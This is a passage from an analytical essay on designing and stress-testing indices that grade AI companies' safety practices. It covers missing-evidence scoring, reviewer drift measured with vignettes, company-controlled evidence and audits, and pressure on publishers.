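| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data, so they differ mostly in what they cover. Most other pairs of agencies differ mainly in how they measure the things they cover. Agencies disagreed even about apparent facts, such as whether the same person is chair and chief executive, on which their data correlated at only 0.59.

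The small share for weights is surprising, because the agencies' priorities differ a lot. For instance, none of KLD's three most important categories is among Moody's top three. This may be partly because an agency that thinks well of a company tends to score it highly on everything, so changing the weights makes less difference. Berg and colleagues found that this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Reviewers of AI companies could be prone to it too, since a strong opinion of xAI or Anthropic might affect their grades in every domain.

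The exact shares depend on the method. Measurement's share rose to 60% with a different set of categories, while an alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement. Weights played a minor role in both. The study compares agencies at one point in time, so it can't show why an agency's ratings change. Still, it suggests that arguing about weights would do little to make AI indices agree. Scope may matter more for them than it does in finance, because some cover only safety frameworks and others cover everything from privacy to military use. Where indices cover the same practice, a comparison should start with how they judged it.

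### Scoring what companies don't disclose

Berg and colleagues set missing category scores to zero, and acknowledge that this assumes poor performance. Anyone building an AI index must also decide how to score a practice that a company says nothing about. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, each have four practices that deserve scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1. Alder discloses all four, but Birch discloses only the two that deserve a 3.

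| Treatment of missing evidence | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Leave the indicator out | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Fill in the average of what other companies disclose, here 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Report the lowest and highest possible scores | 2.0 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

Leaving the indicators out rewards Birch for hiding its weaknesses by raising its grade a full letter. Filling in an average is hardly better, because companies tend to disclose what they do well. Scoring undisclosed indicators as zero gives companies a reason to disclose anything that would earn more than an F, but the index then partly measures openness. A company with excellent security that it can't safely describe would get the same zero as a company with none. A range is the most honest of the four because it shows how much the score depends on missing evidence, but it makes ranking harder. Alder's 2.0 falls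 inside Birch's range, so readers couldn't tell which company was better.

How an index treats missing answers also affects trends. If a company stops answering questions, its score falls when the index counts missing answers as failures, but may rise when the index leaves those indicators out. If the Future of Life Institute had left out the two domains where xAI's missing survey answers probably mattered most, Governance and Accountability and Information Sharing, xAI's average would still have fallen by 0.18 to 0.43. Missing answers could explain some of that drop too, because the survey also covers outside testing and the use of models inside the company.

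The institute leaves reviewers to decide how to treat a company that doesn't disclose information, so a company may lose marks for withholding what its rivals reveal. But no company loses marks when the whole industry withholds the same information. For example, the institute calls spending on cybersecurity to protect models from theft a critical practice, yet it doesn't assess this spending because companies rarely disclose it.

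## A worked design for an AI company index and its stress tests

No index of AI companies yet combines repeated vignettes, re-scored files, published coder-level grades and a model of each reviewer's strictness. The original, untested design below combines all four in a single domain, pre-release testing, over two editions a year apart. It uses nine companies and seven reviewers, as in the AI Safety Index of Summer 2026. Numbers without a source are assumptions.

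### Setting up two editions

The publisher first defines the trait to be measured, here how thoroughly a company tests a new model for serious dangers before anyone outside the company can use it. Reviewers produce the fixed-standard score by grading the testing as if the model were the chatbot in the vignettes. They also grade whether the testing is adequate for the model the company actually sells. This second grade should change as models become more dangerous, so the calculations below exclude it.

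Four questions then divide up the trait. They cover the company's own tests for dangerous abilities, comparisons with what people can do without the model, outside testing, and what the company does when a test goes badly. Each has five grades with written descriptions. For outside testing they might read like this:

| Grade | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Outsiders tested only an earlier version, or had less than a week |
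| 2 | Outsiders had the final version for at least a week |
| 3 | Outsiders had the final version for at least three weeks and could publish without the company's approval |
| 4 | As for 3, and the company had said in advance which results would delay the release |

Of the three vignette companies, Cedar gets a 0, Maple a 1 and Willow a 3. If a company discloses nothing, reviewers mark the evidence as missing instead of giving a 0, and the publisher reports a range. The domain score is the plain average of the four questions, so reviewers can't change the weights between editions without anyone noticing.

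SaferAI has shown that an index can be much more detailed than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It includes all 780 scores, with the passages and reasoning behind each one, so readers can check any score they doubt. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have had 54%. But the scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. Questions about practice need more judgment, so the design also needs vignettes.

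Staff set a closing date for evidence and save the file exactly as reviewers will see it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks when revising them, and that outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a sensible adaptation if the company keeps no log of changes. Staff can write that log themselves by comparing saved copies.

In each edition, the reviewers grade the nine companies and the same six vignettes. Three of the vignettes are Cedar, Maple and Willow, and the others mostly fall between Cedar and Maple, where real companies tend to score. In the second edition, reviewers also re-score three of the previous year's company files, with the names removed as far as possible. Most of the panel should agree at the start to serve in both editions.

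The model is simple:

grade = quality of the case − strictness of the reviewer in that edition + error

Each vignette's quality is the same in both editions, which puts the two editions' grades on a common scale. The panel gives 210 grades to companies and vignettes over the two editions. The model has 37 unknowns: 18 company qualities (nine in each edition), six vignette qualities and 13 strictness figures, with the fourteenth fixed at zero as a reference point. If no grades are missing, its estimate of a company's change in quality is simply the change in the company's average grade minus the change in the vignettes' average, which can be worked out by hand. The model is more useful when some grades are missing.

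The publisher then releases every grade under a reviewer code that stays the same across editions. It also releases the vignettes' average shift and each company's margin of uncertainty.

### How much drift seven reviewers can detect

Two sources of variation limit what the vignettes can show. Reviewers are inconsistent, so a reviewer's grade for an unchanged vignette will typically vary between editions by some amount s even if the reviewer's standards stay put. Reviewers' standards may also drift by different amounts, which typically differ from the average drift by h. One reviewer's average change over v vignettes therefore has a variance of h² + s²/v, and averaging over n reviewers divides that by n:

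standard error of average drift = √(h²/n + s²/(nv))

With h = 0.3, s = 0.6 and v = 6, the variance for one reviewer is 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. The standard error is about 0.15 for seven reviewers and 0.09 for twenty. An s of 0.6 means single grades are typically off by about 0.42, slightly less than the half point assumed for the AI Safety Index.

Seven reviewers' grades give only a rough estimate of how much reviewers vary, so the t-distribution sets a higher threshold for significance. At the usual 5% level, the average measured drift must be at least 2.45 standard errors from zero, or 0.36 of a grade. If the true drift were 0.36, the measured drift would fall below that threshold about half the time, so an 80% chance of detection requires a true drift of 0.49.

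That is the answer if the seven are treated as a sample and the question is whether experts in general have become stricter. But to correct its own scores, the publisher only needs to know how far these seven have moved, because they graded the companies. Differences between their drifts then no longer add uncertainty, and the h²/n term drops out.

| Whose drift | Reviewers | Standard error | Drift with an 80% chance of detection |
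|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in general | 7 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Experts in general | 20 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| This panel only | 7 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| This panel only | 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's Risk Assessment score fell by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and OpenAI's fell by 0.3 to 0.7. A panel of seven reviewers with six vignettes would probably have detected a drift large enough to explain either drop. But the overall scores of the eight companies rated in both editions fell by an average of 0.16, and the panel would have had about a 40% chance of detecting a drift of that size.

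V-Dem could detect much smaller drifts because it has so many coders. Its electoral average fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022, which is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 4 (this is rough, because an index and its questions don't share quite the same scale). About 56 experts who each re-rated the same six vignettes would have an 80% chance of detecting a drift that large, and V-Dem showed vignettes to 599 experts in its first round alone. But the drop of 0.002 in its liberal democracy average during 2025 is too small to test this way. Detecting a drift of that size would take about 18,000 experts, over four times as many as V-Dem has.

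The formula also assumes that all six vignettes shift by the same amount. If standards tighten more for some practices than for others, and the vignettes' shifts typically differ from their average by 0.2, this alone adds an error of about 0.08. Writing more vignettes reduces this error, but recruiting more reviewers does not.

Results for single companies are much less certain. With seven reviewers, the corrected change for one company is typically off by 0.24, compared with 0.12 for the average change across all nine. Readers could therefore learn quite a lot about the industry from the index, but rather little about any one company. In the earlier example, Alder's grade fell by 0.5 and the vignettes' by 0.3, which leaves a corrected fall of 0.2, less than the typical error for one company.

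### Four histories with the same published fall

Suppose that the companies' average grade falls by 0.4 between the two editions. Here are four invented histories that would each produce that fall.

In the first history, a real decline, companies test less and give outsiders fewer days with each model. In the common shift, nothing changes at the companies, but every reviewer becomes stricter. In the history of less visible failings, companies give outsiders the same number of days as before but with a tamer version of the model, and quietly drop some internal tests. The quality of testing falls by 0.8, but only half of that drop is visible in the evidence file. In the changed panel, three of the seven reviewers are replaced by people who grade about 0.9 lower than those who left.

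| | Real decline | Common shift | Less visible failings | Changed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change in testing | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Company grades | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Vignettes, whole panel | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Vignettes, returning reviewers | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Old files, returning reviewers | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Days of outside testing | Fewer | Same | Same | Same |
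| Company grades after correction | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Audit of internal records | Finds the cuts | Finds no cuts | Finds hidden cuts too | Finds no cuts |

Neither the company grades nor a sensitivity analysis can tell the histories apart. The vignettes distinguish changes in the reviewers from changes in the companies, and seven reviewers are enough to detect a shift of 0.4 almost every time. Comparing returning reviewers with the whole panel then distinguishes a shift common to all reviewers from one caused by a change in membership. Four returning reviewers are enough for this comparison when the shift is this large.

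Real decline is harder to distinguish from less visible failings. Outside testing days fell in one history and not in the other, but a company could also openly cut something that nobody counts, and the table would look the same as if it had hidden the cuts. The corrected score rightly falls in either case, but by too little when companies hide half the damage.

Every measure in the table except the audit fails in two cases. If companies hide their failings completely, the other measures stay flat, as they would if nothing had happened. And if a whistleblower reveals this year that companies have always given outsiders a tamer version, grades fall while vignettes and testing days hold steady. That looks as if less visible failings have worsened, when only the reporting has improved. To check, staff can add the new facts to a copy of last year's saved file and have reviewers score it again.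 If the updated file gets as low a grade as this year's, the companies didn't get worse.

If reviewers lost trust in the real companies, the resulting lower scores would also look like a real decline, because neither the vignettes nor the unnamed old files would reveal the loss of trust. With only seven reviewers, including one old file with the company's name on it would give no more than a hint of the problem.

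### Evidence that companies control

A wrong fact in the file misleads all the reviewers at once, however consistent their standards. A recent example concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which the company's *Risk Report* (2026) discussed in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

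METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

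The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. If the seven index reviewers had only the public report, they would all have read that Anthropic was still short of that pace.

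METR learned more because it had unusual access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

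The same investigation shows why an index should be careful with survey answers from companies. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The staff may honestly believe this, but the figure is six times METR's estimate of how much faster the models were improving. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered an earlier risk report, had already warned that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers.

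Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up rival developers. That is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could be dangerous, but readers still have to trust METR on the central conclusion.

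Refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer fully independent either, since a company can also withdraw access. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, which covered the same risk report's section on misaligned models. It neither used that right nor redacted anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes. If a company commissioned ten reviews, five favorable and five critical, and vetoed three of the critical ones, 71% of the published reviews would be favorable instead of 50%. An evidence file should therefore record who paid for each outside review, who could block it and how much the company redacted.

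Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making such reviews routine. Auditors would interview staff and see training processes, governance records and how a company divides its computing power. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the highest, they examine the whole organization and can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and say the top two aren't yet feasible. So even a good audit in 2027 could fail to detect deliberate deception by a company.

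Their safeguards include disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An index needs the same rule. If auditors examined a model in March and the company replaced it in May, a file that closes in June should mark the audit as out of date. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing would mean more work for them. METR's findings at Anthropic support the paper's case all the same.)

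SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

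If an index counted companies with an auditor, the count could jump on December 31 before any auditor had found anything. But the first real audits will probably uncover failings that are years old, so the audited companies' grades may fall while companies without auditors keep theirs. For the first edition that includes audits, the publisher should have reviewers grade each company before and after reading the audit, and compare only the grades given before reading it with those in the previous edition.

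### Pressure on the publisher

Rated parties can also pressure the publisher. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It used laws, official records and questionnaires completed by local lawyers and accountants. Governments advertised their ranks and changed laws to improve them. The Bank abandoned the project in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated data irregularities for the Bank's board.

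WilmerHale found that China was due to fall from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition, at a time when senior Bank leaders were seeking its support for an increase in the Bank's capital. Under pressure from those leaders' offices, staff changed several of China's inputs to improve its ranking. The changes raised China's score by almost one point out of 100 and kept it in 78th place. In the 2020 edition, staff added points to the score of Saudi Arabia, a paying client of the Bank's advisory service, so that it replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role. By 2021 she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board kept her in her post.

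Publishing the formula would not have exposed this, because staff altered the inputs. Anyone who recalculated China's score from the published data would have got the altered result. Publishing each coder's grades has the same weakness if staff can edit them first. In the worked design, staff therefore deposit all the grades with an outside body before anyone calculates a total, and they log every later correction with its date and reason. Each reviewer knows their own code, so they can also check that their published grades are the ones they gave.

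Companies may correct facts in the evidence file, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, but they don't see draft grades. A publisher should also refuse to sell advice to the companies it grades.

### Hours and tired reviewers

Suppose a company file takes a reviewer two hours and a vignette ten minutes. In the second edition, each reviewer would then spend 18 hours on the nine companies, six on the three old files and one on the vignettes. The total would be 175 hours for the panel of seven, or 500 for a panel of twenty. If each reviewer covered all six domains of an index like the AI Safety Index, the work would take 150 hours per person, or nearly four working weeks.

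An index could divide the domains among its reviewers, but its results would be less precise. With only three reviewers in a domain, the smallest panel drift that the index would have an 80% chance of detecting rises from 0.27 to 0.42. It may be better to run the full design in one or two domains and say that trends in the others are unreliable.

Vignettes are the cheapest part. Adding six more would take each reviewer an extra hour and lower the smallest detectable drift from 0.27 to 0.19. If the publisher also wants to know whether experts in general have become stricter, thirteen outsiders could rate just the original six vignettes, which would take 13 hours in total. Old files cost far more, and three of them give only a rough check on the vignettes, so old files are the first thing to cut when money is short.

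Reviewers can read only so many vignettes carefully. If six extra vignettes tired them enough to make their ratings 50% less consistent, the panel would measure its drift slightly less accurately with twelve vignettes than with six. Order matters too, because if reviewers rated the vignettes first in one edition and last in the next, irritability at the end of a long day could be mistaken for a change in standards. Mixing the vignettes with the companies in a different random order for each reviewer prevents this.

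### Whether to publish a single score

The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, called Business Ready, scores economies separately on each topic and gives no overall rank. There is a good case for AI indices to do the same. A single number mixes the two standards, lets good disclosure offset poor testing, and gives anyone who wants to influence the result one target. China's seven places came from a difference of less than one point, and without ranks a government or company would have little reason to lobby over so small a difference.

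The margins of uncertainty are another reason. With seven reviewers, two companies' scores in a domain of the worked design have to differ by about 0.45 before the publisher can say with 95% confidence which company is better. The publisher could list the pairs of companies that it can tell apart. Sorting companies into bands is tidier but can mislead. If three companies score 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4, only the highest and lowest are clearly different, so any line between bands would separate two companies that the publisher can't tell apart.

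On the other hand, a single grade attracts attention that a table of domain scores would not, and companies respond in large part because of that attention. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often react to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. If the index published only domain scores, journalists would probably average them and print the result without a margin of error.

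That last objection is the strongest, but it doesn't require the publisher to print an overall grade to two decimals. The publisher could give each domain's fixed-standard and current-standard scores, with their margins, and explain why it doesn't add them up. If funders insist on a headline, "five of nine companies tested less thoroughly than last year, by an unchanged standard" would be more informative than a C+, provided all five declines are larger than their margins.
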